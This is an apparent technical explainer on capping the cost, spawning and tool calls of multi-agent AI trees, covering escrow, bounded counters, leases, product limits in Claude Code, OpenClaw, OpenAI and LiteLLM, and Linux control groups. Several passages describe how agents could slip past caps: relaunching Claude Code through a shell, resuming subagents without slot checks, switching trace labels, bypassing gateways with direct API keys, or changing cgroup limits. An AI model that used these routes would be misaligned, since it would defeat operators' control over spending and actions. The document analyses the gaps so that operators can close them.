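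Khan recommends two other settings for controlling the cost of reasoning, but neither sets a firm limit. The first is the effort level, which Anthropic calls soft guidance with no guaranteed token count. The second is a separate budget for thinking tokens, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as "a target rather than a strict cap". Claude models from version 4.7 on reject requests that include this budget. Both settings can lower the average cost, but a reservation should rely on the output limit.

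Hidden reasoning still makes reservations expensive. A model can reach the output limit before it writes any of its answer, and the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out with these models. On Claude Fable 5.2, that allowance would cost $1. Each request must also reserve money for its input, so a $5 pool could have at most four such requests open at once.

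The guarantee also depends on the service enforcing the output limit in every request. An operator can easily check this by comparing the output billed for each request with its limit, and can stop the tree if the billed output is higher.

Some requests involve more than one run of a model. OpenAI's pro mode does extra work to produce a single answer, and OpenAI bills the tokens from all of it. An operator would need to confirm that the output limit covers this work before using that limit to calculate a reservation. A single request can also start subagents on OpenAI's servers. The example in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* reviews a code change with up to three of them at a time. To reserve money for such a request, the software needs a maximum for the whole group, which a limit on how many subagents run at once doesn't provide.

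## Escrow and bounded counters: dividing a quota in advance

In Khan's locked version, every reservation goes through one counter, so a subagent that can't reach the counter can't spend anything. Databases had the same problem decades earlier, when several offices sold from one stock or drew on one account. The solution was to hand out parts of the remaining quantity in advance. Each holder can use its part without asking anyone, and the total stays within its limit even if the holders lose contact with each other. But an unreachable holder may leave its part unused.

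### Escrow: locking an amount instead of a record

A database transaction is a group of changes that must either all take effect or all fail. Databases usually prevent races by locking a record while a transaction changes it, which makes other transactions wait. This works badly for long transactions, such as an order that stays open while the customer decides. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) proposed locking only the quantity that the transaction might need.

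Putting a quantity in escrow means reserving it for a transaction. The database settles the reservation when the transaction commits (completes successfully) and returns the whole quantity if it aborts. O'Neil compares escrow to an advance on travel expenses.

While transactions are open, the final stock is uncertain, so the database tracks the lowest and highest values it could reach. O'Neil's example starts with 100 items:

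| Event | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 puts 50 in escrow | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 asks for 50, with at least 20 to remain: refused | 50 | 100 |
| Transaction 2 puts 20 in escrow, with at least 30 to remain | 30 | 100 |
| Transaction 1 asks for 20 more: refused | 30 | 100 |
| Transaction 3 prepares to add 30 | 30 | 130 |
| Transaction 1 commits | 30 | 80 |
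| Transaction 2 aborts | 50 | 80 |
| Transaction 3 commits | 80 | 80 |

Transaction 2's first request would have fitted if transaction 1 had later aborted, but the database refuses it because it checks every request against the worst combination of outcomes. An earlier design made such requests wait. O'Neil preferred to refuse them immediately, because waiting transactions can block each other indefinitely when each holds something that another needs.

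Escrow also limits the damage from a broken connection. O'Neil describes an international company that sets aside money for a deal on another continent and then loses contact with the other office. Only the money for that deal is stuck, and the company can keep using the rest of its account.

### The demarcation protocol: lower one limit before raising another

O'Neil's stock record is still kept in one place, and every transaction has to reach it. *The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) instead gives each site its own limit. In the paper's example, two air bases have 80 aircraft each and must keep at least 100 between them. If each base has a lower limit of 50, either can send away 30 aircraft without consulting the other.

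The same method works for a spending cap. Suppose two sites share $100, with a limit of $50 each, and site A is about to pass $10 to site B.

1. Site A lowers its own limit to $40.
2. It sends B a message about the change.
3. Site B raises its limit to $60.

Between the first and last steps, the limits add up to $90, so the sites can't overspend. In the reverse order, they would temporarily add up to $110. If the message never arrives, $10 becomes unusable, but the cap still holds. A site that needs more allowance has to request it from the other site, which may deny the request.

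Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina calculated how much this speeds up a two-site database, compared with a conventional method in which both sites take part in every transaction. Throughput rose from 308 to 563 transactions a second for short transactions that stayed within the local limits, but only from 13.3 to 16.6 for transactions that ran for a tenth of a second. Requests to a model usually take even longer, so an agent tree would gain little speed. The main benefit would be that each site can keep working when the connection between sites fails.

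The protocol's messages contain only the amount of the change. If site B processed the same message twice, it would raise its limit to $70, and the two limits would add up to $110. Software that resends missing messages therefore needs a way to recognise duplicates.

### The bounded counter

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, designed a bounded counter that tolerates lost, late and repeated messages. It is a conflict-free replicated data type, which means its copies can change separately and still merge into the same result. Most of these types can't enforce a limit on a total, but *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) explains that the bounded counter can because it has escrow built in.

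The counter's basic unit is a right, which permits its holder to use one unit of the total. For a spending cap, one right could stand for one dollar. Each site keeps a copy, called a replica, of two sets of figures:

- R is a matrix. The entry R[i][i] is the number of rights created at site i, and R[i][j] is the number that site i has ever transferred to site j.
- U is a vector, or list, in which U[i] is the number of rights that site i has used.

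The rights that site i has left are those it created, plus those it received, minus those it gave away, minus those it used:

rights(i) = R[i][i] + Σ R[j][i] − Σ R[i][j] − U[i],

where both sums run over all other sites j. To spend n dollars, site i must have at least n rights, and it then adds n to U[i]. To transfer n rights to site j, it must also have at least n, and it adds n to R[i][j]. When two replicas exchange data, each keeps the larger value of every entry. The entries are running totals that never fall, so a repeated or outdated message changes nothing.

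The total can't exceed the limit, even though the replicas may be out of date:

1. Only site i changes row i of R and the entry U[i]. Its replica therefore always includes everything it has spent or given away.
2. The only figures it may be missing for this calculation are recent transfers from other sites, which would increase its rights. So the number it calculates is never higher than the true number.
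3. A site spends or transfers only what it calculates it has. No site's true number of rights ever falls below zero.
4. Add up the true rights of all the sites. Every transfer appears once as a plus and once as a minus, so transfers cancel out. What remains is the rights created minus the rights used.
5. This sum can't be negative. If the sites created B rights in all, they can't have used more than B.

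None of these steps depends on messages arriving. The argument holds only if each site processes its operations one at a time, since two simultaneous requests could otherwise use the same right. It also requires that no site lose its records. If a site spent $20 and then restored a backup from when it had spent $5, it could spend the other $15 again.

Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter in three data centres, in the eastern and western United States and in Europe. Clients repeatedly subtracted from a counter that started at 6,000 and was not supposed to fall below zero. An ordinary replicated counter fell below zero, and fell further when there were more clients, but the bounded counter never did. Most operations needed no contact with another data centre, and the few slow ones occurred when a site had to fetch more rights.

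To make such delays rare, a site that is running low requests rights in the background. It asks a better-supplied site for half the difference between their holdings. This helps until the budget is nearly gone. If four sites have 50 cents each, none can reserve $1.36 for the large model request described in the previous section, although together they have $2. A site would first have to collect rights from two others.

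The full matrix also grows with the square of the number of replicas, so a tree of 156 agents with one replica each would need 24,336 entries. Balegas and colleagues show how a replica can keep only about four entries per participant, but it is simpler to give each data centre or machine one replica and let its agents share a locked counter. Balegas and colleagues also treat each data centre as a single replica.

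A model request usually uses less of the quota than the site reserved for it. The site can't lower U[i] when it settles the request, because the next exchange of data might restore the higher figure. It can instead record the full reservation in U[i] and then add the unused part to R[i][i] as new rights.

### A $100 budget with one site out of contact

Suppose four sites share a budget of $100. Site A creates 100 rights and transfers 25 to each of the others. A then spends $15, B spends all of its $25, and C spends $10. D has spent nothing when its connection fails.

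The budget has $50 left, of which D holds $25. Site B now needs $10. It can't get anything from D, but C has $15 and transfers $10, which B spends. The counter's true state is then:

| Rights from | To A | To B | To C | To D | Spent (U) | Rights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

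For site B, the formula gives 0 + (25 + 10) − 0 − 35 = 0. The four sites have spent $60 and have $40 left.

A, B and C can spend another $15 between them. After that they refuse every request, even if D is idle and the total is only $75. D can meanwhile spend up to $25 without contacting anyone. The final total is therefore between $75 and $100, so up to $25 may go unspent.

If each site instead kept a copy of the shared total, every copy would show $50 left when the connection failed. A, B and C could spend that $50, and D could spend it again, for a total of $150. If all four sites lost contact with each other at that moment, the total could reach $250.

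When a site loses contact, dividing the budget in advance wastes at most the share that site holds. If every site could instead spend from its last known total, each separated group could use the whole remaining budget, so total spending could reach that amount multiplied by the number of groups.

Zhu and Wang prove that if groups of agents lose contact with one another, each group can use at most the budget assigned to it when contact broke.

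### Agent libOS: charge the maximum when the outcome is unclear

Agent libOS, the runtime that counts each agent's usage against that agent and all its ancestors, resembles O'Neil's escrow more than the bounded counter because its agents don't hold separate stores of rights at separate sites. The runtime writes each reservation to durable storage so that it survives a crash.

According to Zhang, the runtime charges the observed use if it has a measurement, and releases the reservation if it can certify that the request never started. If the request may have been sent and no better measurement exists, the runtime charges the maximum.

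Suppose the runtime reserves 10,000 tokens for a request and crashes before the reply arrives. If the request used only 2,000, counting all 10,000 against the quota would make 8,000 unused tokens unavailable. Releasing the whole reservation would let another agent claim the 2,000 tokens that had already been used.

Copying an agent from a checkpoint could also create new allowance. If the agent has 50,000 tokens left and the system copies its budget too, there would be two agents with 50,000 each. Agent libOS prevents this by reserving the copy's budget from that of its current parent.

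These limits don't cap the bill directly. Zhang notes that the counters don't represent the provider's billing or money spent. The runtime counts a model call and its retries as one logical call, so if a reply is lost and the provider charges for both the first attempt and the retry, the bill could be higher than expected from the reservation.

### Concordat: why allowances can't be negative

Concordat subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's budget, much as the demarcation protocol lowers one limit before raising another. A child's budget must also be limited for anything that is limited for its parent.

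*Concordat* reports that version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If a parent with $10 gave a child an allowance of −$5, subtracting −5 from 10 would leave the parent with $15. The two budgets would still add up to $10, so a check of the sum would pass. But the child can't spend a negative amount to offset the parent's extra $5, so the pair could overspend by $5. After ten such handovers, the parent would have $60.

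The proof for the bounded counter would fail for the same reason, because it depends on every site's rights being zero or more. Version 0.0.4 of Concordat requires all amounts to be finite and non-negative. It also fixed a second fault that let runs continue after they had exhausted their dollar budget.

Concordat counts tokens and tool calls itself but has no data on model prices, so the dollar limit still depends on the application to report each cost. If the application reports no costs, the dollar budget never runs out.

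### Allowance in transit and agents with two parents

Zhu and Wang combine division in advance with Agent libOS's caution about unclear outcomes. At every moment, their protocol accounts for the whole budget:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

An allowance in transit has left one agent but hasn't reached the next, and neither can spend it. A quarantined amount belongs to a request that may have run. If nobody can determine whether it ran, the operator can mark the amount as forfeited, which permanently removes it from use. The equation makes waste visible, whereas a record of spending would show only that the total was below the limit.

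The protocol also covers agents with more than one parent. Suppose two research agents pass work and an allowance to the same reviewer. If both allowances came from the same original $10, adding them would give the reviewer $20. The protocol records where each unit came from and rejects the combination if any unit appears twice.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol by exploring small models of it and by deliberately crashing a two-process implementation. The budget held in every test, but none involved a production system. The guarantee depends on every protected action going through a gateway that enforces the maximum charge.

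### Leases: recovering allowance from a crashed holder

If site D never comes back, its $25 stays unused. A lease is a common remedy for resources held by crashed programs. It gives the holder a right that expires after a fixed period, such as ten minutes, unless the holder renews it.

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes CapLease, a system that gives an agent's authorisation a validity period and a fixed number of uses. CapLease stores the authorisation in a lasting record and returns the same record if the agent repeats its request, even from a new session. An agent that crashes and restarts therefore can't get a fresh budget by asking again, unlike in the products described earlier that reset the count after a restart or when a session resumed.

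Expiry is less useful for recovering money. Suppose D's lease runs out and the operator gives its $25 to B. If D keeps running, both sites can spend the same $25, and total spending can reach $125. D might have missed the renewal only because its connection was slow. It might also have checked the time just before expiry, paused, and sent its request afterwards.

Waiting longer before reissuing the quota helps if clocks are accurate and delays have a known maximum. Without that maximum, no wait is long enough. Zhu and Wang show that a timeout can't distinguish a request that never ran from one whose reply is late.

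Even if D has stopped by the time its lease expires, it may have spent $18 during the lease and crashed before reporting it. If the operator then reissues the full $25, the total can reach $118. Balegas and colleagues say that the surviving sites can recover a failed site's rights from their own copies of the counter, but those copies may lack the site's most recent spending.

An agent's share of the quota is easier to recover under a concurrency limit than under a spending cap. Once the operator is certain that an agent has stopped, another can take its place, whatever the first one did. With a spending cap, the operator also needs to know how much the agent spent.

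If the operator reissues allowance without this information, then

final total ≤ B + all allowance reissued while its earlier holders' spending was unknown.

If the same $25 goes to a fourth holder after each of the first three wrongly appears dead, all four can spend it, so the bound on total spending from a $100 budget is $175.

Zhu and Wang require two things before anyone can reuse an allowance. The first is a fence, a rule that makes the gateway reject new requests from the old holder. Each holder's authority has a generation number, and the gateway accepts only requests with the current number. The second is proof of what happened to every earlier request, because the fence doesn't cancel requests the gateway has already accepted.

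A fence works only at gateways the operator can reach. If D has its own gateway on the far side of a broken connection, the operator can't install the fence there. If D has an API key that lets it contact the model service directly, it can bypass the gateway. In both cases the safe choice is to leave the $25 charged to D.

Smaller allotments put less money at risk. If each site receives $5 at a time, losing contact with one site strands at most $5, and wrongly reissuing its allowance adds at most $5 to total spending. But a $100 budget then needs 20 allotments instead of 4, so the sites must contact each other more often. Each allotment must also be at least as large as the largest reservation.

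Whether to reissue a lost allotment also depends on the consequences of overspending. If reissuing it could put a research job $5 over budget, that may still be better than leaving the job unfinished. But a second payment to a supplier or an extra change to a live system may be impossible to undo, so in those cases an operator should not reissue the allotment until it is known what happened to the original.

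## Counting spawns and tool calls: Claude Code, OpenClaw, LiteLLM and Linux

Each spawn or tool call counts as one, so a single counter can in principle enforce a cap on either exactly. But agent products count different things over different parts of the tree, and some allow thousands of agents where a user might expect twenty.

### Claude Code: 20 slots for a whole session

By default, Claude Code lets subagents nest three levels below the main conversation and lets 20 run at once across all levels. When 20 are running, the next attempt to start one fails with an error that includes an instruction to the model not to retry. Claude Code doesn't give subagents at the lowest level the tool for starting more.

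A full session refuses new subagents instead of making them wait, which prevents deadlock. Suppose 20 subagents fill the slots and each asks for a child. A parent normally waits for its children's reports, so if the requests waited for a free slot, all 20 parents would hold a slot while waiting for another, and none would finish. After a refusal, each parent can do the work itself. Waiting parents presumably still take up slots, so if five subagents started three children each, all 20 slots would be full but only 15 agents would be working.

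More than 20 subagents can run at once despite the limit. Claude can resume a finished subagent to give it more work, and according to Anthropic, a resumed subagent takes a slot without a check against the limit. Claude could start 20 subagents, let them finish, start another 20, and then resume the first 20, for a total of 40 running at once. Each further batch could add 20 more, so the total has no fixed maximum. Copies of the conversation that the user starts by hand also take slots without a check.

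Claude Code deliberately stops enforcing the 20-subagent limit when a setting called ultracode is on. Claude then plans a scripted workflow for every substantial task. Claude Code also hides its warning about large workflows and, in one permission mode, no longer asks the user to approve the first one. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, this is because users who turn ultracode on have already agreed to large runs. An organisation can block ultracode only by turning off workflows altogether.

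### OpenClaw: a separate count for each parent

OpenClaw counts subagents separately for each agent that starts them. By default, an agent can have five active children, and nesting can go five levels deep. A second limit allows eight of an agent's children to run at once, but it has no effect at the default settings because an agent can't have more than five active children.

With c children per agent and d levels, the largest possible number of active subagents is

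c + c² + … + c^d.

OpenClaw accepts up to 20 children per agent, which gives the following totals:

| Levels | 5 children per agent | 20 children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 420 |
| 3 | 155 | 8,420 |
| 4 | 780 | 168,420 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 3,368,420 |

The defaults therefore permit 3,905 active subagents, which is probably more than an operator who sets a limit of "5" intends. The highest settings permit over 3 million, although only eight of each agent's 20 children could execute at once. The computer would run out of memory, or the model service would start refusing requests, long before the count got that high.

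Unlike Claude Code, OpenClaw gives each nested agent its own execution slots, so that agent's children don't use the root's. Each extra level therefore multiplies the number of possible agents at the bottom by five, whereas deeper nesting in Claude Code changes the shape of the tree without adding slots.

An operator could limit an OpenClaw tree to 20 subagents at once by allowing one level with 20 children, or two levels with four children per agent (4 + 16 = 20). The two-level setting would stop the root from starting a fifth child even if nothing else were running. Dividing a budget among several sites in advance causes the same waste.

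Counting per parent does keep one busy branch from taking every slot, and agents don't need access to a shared counter. It also stops a single agent from directly starting hundreds of children, which is OpenClaw's stated purpose for the limit. OpenClaw applies a new depth limit to existing sessions, so lowering the limit removes the spawning tools from agents that are now too deep.

### OpenAI: one count for the tree and no fixed depth

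OpenAI's limits differ between its agent products. In the Responses API, a single limit caps how many subagents can run at once across the whole tree, not counting the root agent. The default is 3. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the tree's depth or on the total number of subagents. In the newer Agents API, the default is 6 at once, again not counting the root agent.

Codex's current documentation describes a limit on open subagent threads per session, not counting the main thread. If the user doesn't set the limit, Codex chooses it, and OpenAI doesn't give the number. The documentation no longer lists a depth setting. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Subagents*, gave defaults of six open threads and one level of nesting. It warned that deeper nesting could turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of spawning.

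Codex counts open threads, and a finished subagent's thread may stay open until Codex closes it, presumably taking a slot that another subagent could use. In *Sub Agent Limit Bug*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes a long session in which Codex would run only two subagents at once instead of the usual six. Waiting twelve hours didn't help, but restarting the editor and opening a new session did. The cause is unknown, but finished subagents holding their slots would produce this pattern. If so, the limit would still hold, but the user would lose four of the six slots.

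### Twenty at a time can mean 4,000 in a night

A concurrency limit doesn't restrict how many agents a tree starts in all. Suppose Claude Code keeps all 20 slots full with subagents that each run for three minutes. In ten hours, each slot can hold 200 subagents one after another, so the session can start

20 × 200 = 4,000 subagents

without ever exceeding its limit. If each costs 30 cents, they cost $1,200. With subagents that run for only 30 seconds, the total would be 24,000.

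A lifetime limit of 100 would stop the same session after about 15 minutes. Claude Code has no such limit for ordinary subagents, but it has one for workflows, in which a script written by Claude starts the agents. One workflow run can start at most 1,000 agents in total, which Anthropic says is to prevent runaway loops. By default, up to 16 agents run at once, or fewer on a computer with few processors, and the user can set this number from 1 to 256.

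Running more agents at a time makes a run reach the same total sooner. If each agent takes three minutes, a run would reach 1,000 agents in a little over three hours with 16 running at a time, and in 12 minutes with 256.

But the limit of 1,000 applies to each run, and with ultracode on, a single request can lead to several runs in a row. Anthropic gives the example of one workflow to understand the code, one to change it and one to verify the change. Together they could start 3,000 agents. Claude Code also restarts an agent that stops producing output, up to five times. If restarts don't count as new agents, one run could include as many as 6,000 attempts. The tokens from failed attempts stay in the run's total. Subagents can't start more workflows, though, because Claude Code doesn't give any of them the workflow tool.

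| Product | What it counts | Counted over | Default at once | Default depth | Lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, subagents | Running subagents | Session | 20 | 3 | None |
| Claude Code, workflows | Running agents | One run | 16 | Not given | 1,000 per run |
| OpenClaw | Active children | One parent | 5 | 5 | Not given |
| OpenAI, Responses API | Active subagents | Whole tree | 3 | No limit | None |
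| OpenAI, Agents API | Running subagents | Session | 6 | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, Codex | Open subagent threads | Session | Chosen by Codex | Not given | Not given |

A spending cap indirectly limits how many subagents a tree can start over its lifetime, if every subagent costs something. With a $5 cap and subagents that cost at least 2 cents each, a tree can start about 250, plus any that start before their siblings' costs are added to the total. The limit is loose when some subagents are very cheap.

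Developers can also add a lifetime limit themselves. In *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*, valtahomes asked how to do this in DeepAgents, a library for building agents. Another forum user suggested checking a counter before each delegation and then raising it by one. The sample code keeps the counter in the data that agents pass to each other. That works if agents run one after another, but parallel branches may start from the same copy of the data and both use the last allowed delegation.

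### Why asking for fewer subagents is not a limit

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that this model delegates more readily than earlier ones, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. It suggests instructing the model to delegate only large, independent pieces of work and to "keep spawn counts low". Alternatively, it suggests "deterministic caps" on the number of agents, which in Claude Code means the limits on depth, concurrency and spending.

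When Opus 5 runs with Claude Code's standard system prompt, Claude Code adds an instruction not to start subagents unless asked, but leaves the tool for starting them available. Anthropic says such an instruction "only steers Claude" and advises developers to set the limits as well.

An instruction can still save a lot of money. Suppose each agent starts two subagents on average, down to three levels below the root. The average tree then has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 agents. If an instruction reduces the average to one subagent per agent, the tree has only 4. But these are averages, and an agent can still misjudge a task and start 50 subagents despite the instruction. A limit in the software blocks the excess spawns regardless of the model's output.

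The instruction also presumably doesn't reach most subagents, because they start with their own system prompt instead of Claude Code's, even though they may be able to start subagents too. Developers who write their own system prompt don't get the instruction either.

The same applies to the size setting for workflows. The default, "medium", gives Claude a target of fewer than ten agents, but Anthropic calls it advice, and a prompt that needs a different scale can override it. The "Large workflow" warning appears when a run schedules more than 25 agents or its projected token use passes 1.5 million. It doesn't pause the run, so it helps only if somebody is watching.

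### LiteLLM: a call limit that depends on a label

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that sits between agents and the companies that serve models. Since requests pass through it, it can count them for agents built with different software. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes how to limit the number of model calls a session makes and the dollars it spends. Its example allows up to 25 calls and $5 per session.

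The gateway increments a counter with every model call and returns an error once the counter exceeds 25. If it increments and checks the counter in one step, exactly 25 calls get through, however many agents make them at once. The dollar limit is less exact because the gateway adds each call's cost only after the call succeeds, as in Anthropic's session budgets. The sample error message shows a session that stopped at $5.0032.

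To group calls into sessions, the gateway uses a trace identifier, a label that the caller sends with each request. The limit covers a whole tree only if every agent in the tree sends the same label. Suppose a root and its 20 subagents each use a different one. The gateway then treats them as 21 sessions, which may make

21 × 25 = 525 calls

and spend $105, plus any overshoot. An agent that used a new label for every call would never reach either limit.

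Operators can have the gateway reject any agent call that has no label. This catches calls where a developer forgot the label, but not calls where a subagent sends the wrong one, because LiteLLM's documentation describes no check that a subagent uses its parent's label. A safer design would issue one access key per tree and have the gateway identify the session from the key. Agents in the tree then couldn't get a new allowance by changing a label, though they still could by obtaining another key.

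The counters also expire after an hour by default. If the hour starts with the first call, a ten-hour job gets ten allowances, for a total of 250 calls and $50. If each call restarts the hour, the job gets a new allowance only after an hour without calls. Operators can extend the period, and a limit meant to cover the whole job needs a period longer than the job could take.

### What counts as one action

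LiteLLM's limit of 25 applies to model calls, so it restricts tool calls only indirectly. A model can request several tool calls in one response. At four per response, 25 model calls could lead to 100 tool calls.

Claude Code has a similar setting for the number of turns each subagent may take. When a subagent reaches the maximum, Claude Code returns its unfinished work to the parent, and Claude can resume the subagent. The setting is useful for catching an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't limit the total across subagents. Twenty subagents with 30 turns each may take 600 turns, and more if Claude resumes them.

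Even an exact count of tool calls may be a poor measure of what the tree does. Reading a file and running a shell command each count as one call, but the command could start a script that changes 1,000 database records. A limit of 20 tool calls would therefore be much too loose for the outage-response agent, which is allowed at most 20 writes to live systems. It would also be too strict, because harmless reads would use it up. The operator should instead count writes at the database or at a gateway that every write must pass through.

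Shell commands cause the same problem for spawning caps. A subagent that can run commands could use one to start Claude Code again as a separate program. The new session would have its own 20 slots and three levels, and its subagents wouldn't count toward the original session's limit, so ten such commands could add 200 subagents.

### Linux: charging a new process to every group above it

Programs that keep starting copies of themselves have long posed the same threat to operating systems. Linux can limit this with control groups, which are sets of processes (running programs) that share limits on resources. Groups can contain other groups. One limit caps how many processes a group may contain at once, and threads (separate lines of execution within a program) count toward it.

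A program can't create a process by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a function called fork or clone. The source code of the Linux kernel shows how it then checks the limits:

1. The kernel adds one to the count of the group that the new process would join. The addition is indivisible and returns the new count.
2. It compares the new count with the group's limit.
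3. If the count is within the limit, the kernel does the same for the group above, and continues up through the hierarchy.
4. If the count is too high for any group, the kernel subtracts the one it added from each group charged so far. The creation fails with an error.
5. If every group has room, the charges stay and the process starts.

Suppose an operator places an agent tree in a group with a limit of 100 processes. Inside that group, a research group has a limit of 60 and a testing group has a limit of 70. The research group contains 55 processes and the testing group contains 45.

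| Event | Research (limit 60) | Testing (limit 70) | Whole tree (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| A testing process asks for a new one | 55 | 46 | 101 |
| The kernel undoes both charges and refuses | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Ten research processes finish | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| A testing process asks again and succeeds | 45 | 46 | 91 |

The limits of the two inner groups add up to 130, but together they can't create more than 100 processes because every process also counts toward the whole tree's limit. The testing group can use room that the research group leaves free, but neither can take all 100. A strict even split would have stopped the research group at 50. Agent libOS applies the same idea to tokens and other resources by counting what an agent uses against that agent and all its ancestors.

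The kernel adds to the count before comparing it with the limit, which prevents the race that occurred in Khan's unlocked Python program. Suppose the limit is 100, the tree has 99 processes, and two of them each try to create another at the same instant. One addition returns 100 and the other returns 101. The kernel allows the request that brought the count to 100 and rejects the other, undoing its addition, so the tree never has more than 100 processes even though the count briefly reaches 101.

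With this method, if a process finishes while the kernel is about to undo a charge, another request may fail even though a place has just become free. This hardly matters in practice, because the place is available again almost immediately.

### How a group can still exceed its limit

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, fork and clone can't take a group above its limit. But the kernel doesn't apply the limit when an operator reorganises groups, and the documentation gives two ways this can leave a group over its limit.

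If a group has 80 processes and an operator lowers its limit to 50, all 80 keep running, but the kernel refuses new ones until the count falls to 49.

An operator can also push the group over its limit by moving existing processes into it. Moving 30 processes into a group that has 90 processes and a limit of 100 brings it to 120. In both cases the excess comes from processes that already existed, and the group can't create any more until enough of them finish. The size of the overshoot is therefore known as soon as the operator makes the change.

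In an emergency, an operator can lower the limit to stop an agent tree from creating more processes while deciding which existing ones to end. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, a limit of 1 stops a command shell from starting another process, because the shell itself already counts as one.

### What the kernel counts and what it misses

A new process starts in its parent's control group. If an agent runs a shell command that starts a script, and the script starts another copy of Claude Code, the kernel counts all these processes in the original group, regardless of which program created them or whether any agent software recorded them. It would therefore count all ten extra sessions that Claude Code missed.

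The kernel's limit covers only processes, though, and an agent isn't necessarily a process. Khan's three subagents all ran on one thread of a single Python program, so the kernel would have counted them as one. A program could run 1,000 subagents this way without raising the count. But a single agent that compiles a large piece of software may start dozens of processes. A limit of 100 processes is therefore not equivalent to a limit of 100 agents, and operators need to set the process limit high enough for ordinary tools to run.

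Processes on other machines are also outside the group. A subagent that runs on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers adds to the local count only when it runs commands locally. The operator must also prevent agents from changing the limit or moving processes to another group, which an agent with administrator rights could do.

The limit is off by default, and like any concurrency limit, it doesn't restrict how many processes a group runs in total over time.

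## The Resource Controller: permits for a tree that grows

The Linux kernel can count processes exactly because they all run on one machine and only that kernel can create them. In a tree spread over many machines, each check requires messages between them. In *Local Management of a Global Resource in a Communication Network*, Afek, Awerbuch and colleagues (1987) looked for a way to cap a network's total activity without sending too many messages. Their resource controller works on a tree of computers, and new computers can join while it runs, much as subagents join an agent tree.

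### What the controller guarantees

Every event that counts toward the cap has to wait for a permit. An event can be sending a message, selling a ticket, using a unit of processor time, or adding a node to the tree. In an agent tree, the nodes would be agents, so a parent would need a permit before it could start a child.

Korman and Kutten (2013), in *Controller and estimator for dynamic networks*, define an (M,W)-controller by two conditions:

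- It grants at most M permits.
- It eventually answers every request with a permit or a refusal. If it refuses any request, it eventually grants at least M − W permits in total.

M is the limit, and W is the most waste the designer will accept. With M = 100 and W = 10, a tree can start at most 100 subagents, and if the controller ever refuses one, at least 90 others get permits, some possibly after the refusal. A refused agent can therefore conclude only that at most 10 permits will go unused, not that all 100 are gone.

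Used permits never return to the pool, so a refusal is final, and a parent has no reason to wait for a free place as it might under a concurrency limit. This suits a lifetime limit on subagents or a cap on tool calls.

The method works less well for money. If one permit stood for one cent, reserving $1.36 for a model request would take 136 permits. If the request then cost only 12 cents, the protocol has no step for returning the other 124.

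### One permit at a time from the root

In the simplest controller, the root keeps all the permits. A request travels from parent to parent up to the root, and a permit or a refusal travels back down. This controller never exceeds the limit and wastes no permits, so W is zero.

The drawback is the number of messages. In a chain of 1,000 nodes, a request from the bottom crosses 999 links in each direction. A thousand such requests take almost two million messages. With n nodes and M permits, the worst case is on the order of n·M messages.

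Planning the deliveries is difficult because no node knows where the next request will come from. If one node knew all the requests in advance, it could plan the deliveries so that the number of messages grew only in proportion to n.

### Bins along the tree

A better controller can save messages because one message can carry any number of permits. Afek and colleagues gave each node a bin for storing them. A request takes a permit from a nearby bin. An empty bin first refills from its supervisor, a bin higher up, which does the same if it is empty too. Long trips still occur, but each brings permits for many later requests.

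The size of a bin and the place of its supervisor depend on the node's exact distance from the root. This works as long as nodes only join at the bottom, because a new node there doesn't change any other node's distance. Inserting a node in the middle makes the whole arrangement of bins wrong, because every node below it moves one level further from the root, and those nodes may not be notified of the change.

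### Packages that split on the way down

Korman and Kutten replaced the fixed bins with packages of permits, and any node can store a package of any size. A request climbs the tree until it finds a package whose size roughly matches the distance it has climbed, so it takes a small package from nearby or a large one from far away. If it reaches the root without finding one, the root makes a package of suitable size.

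The package then travels down towards the node that made the request. About halfway, it splits in two. One half stays there for later requests and the other continues, splitting again at each stage, until a permit reaches the node.

Suppose a node eight links below the root makes eight requests in a row. In a simplified version of the method, without the constants in the real formulas, the first request brings eight permits from the root. Four stay four links above the node, two stay two links above it, one stays one link above it, and the node uses the last. The later requests use up these stores:

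| Request | Source of the permits | Links the permits cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Package of 8 at the root | 8 |
| 2 | Package of 1, one link up | 1 |
| 3 | Package of 2, two links up | 2 |
| 4 | Package of 1, one link up | 1 |
| 5 | Package of 4, four links up | 4 |
| 6 | Package of 1, one link up | 1 |
| 7 | Package of 2, two links up | 2 |
| 8 | Package of 1, one link up | 1 |

The permits cross 20 links in total, compared with 64 if each came separately from the root. The saving grows with distance. If a node 1,024 links below the root makes 1,024 requests, the same pattern takes 6 links per permit instead of 1,024.

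Distance is measured as each request climbs, so the tree can change shape between requests. Adding a node in the middle doesn't require moving any stored permits. When a node leaves, it passes its permits and any waiting requests to its parent, and its children become the parent's children. In an agent tree, this would let a coordinating agent finish while its subagents continue under the coordinator's parent.

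But a departure also needs a permit, which counts toward the same total as an arrival. If 50 subagents start and then leave the tree, they use up a limit of 100. To limit only the number of starts, an operator could keep finished agents in the tree as inactive entries, which need no second permit.

### How the controller limits waste

Permits stored on one branch may be unavailable to the others. If the tree in the example had only eight permits, the first request would move them all to one branch. A request from another branch would then fail even though seven permits were unused. The real method therefore has to limit its stores so that they never hold more than W permits in total.

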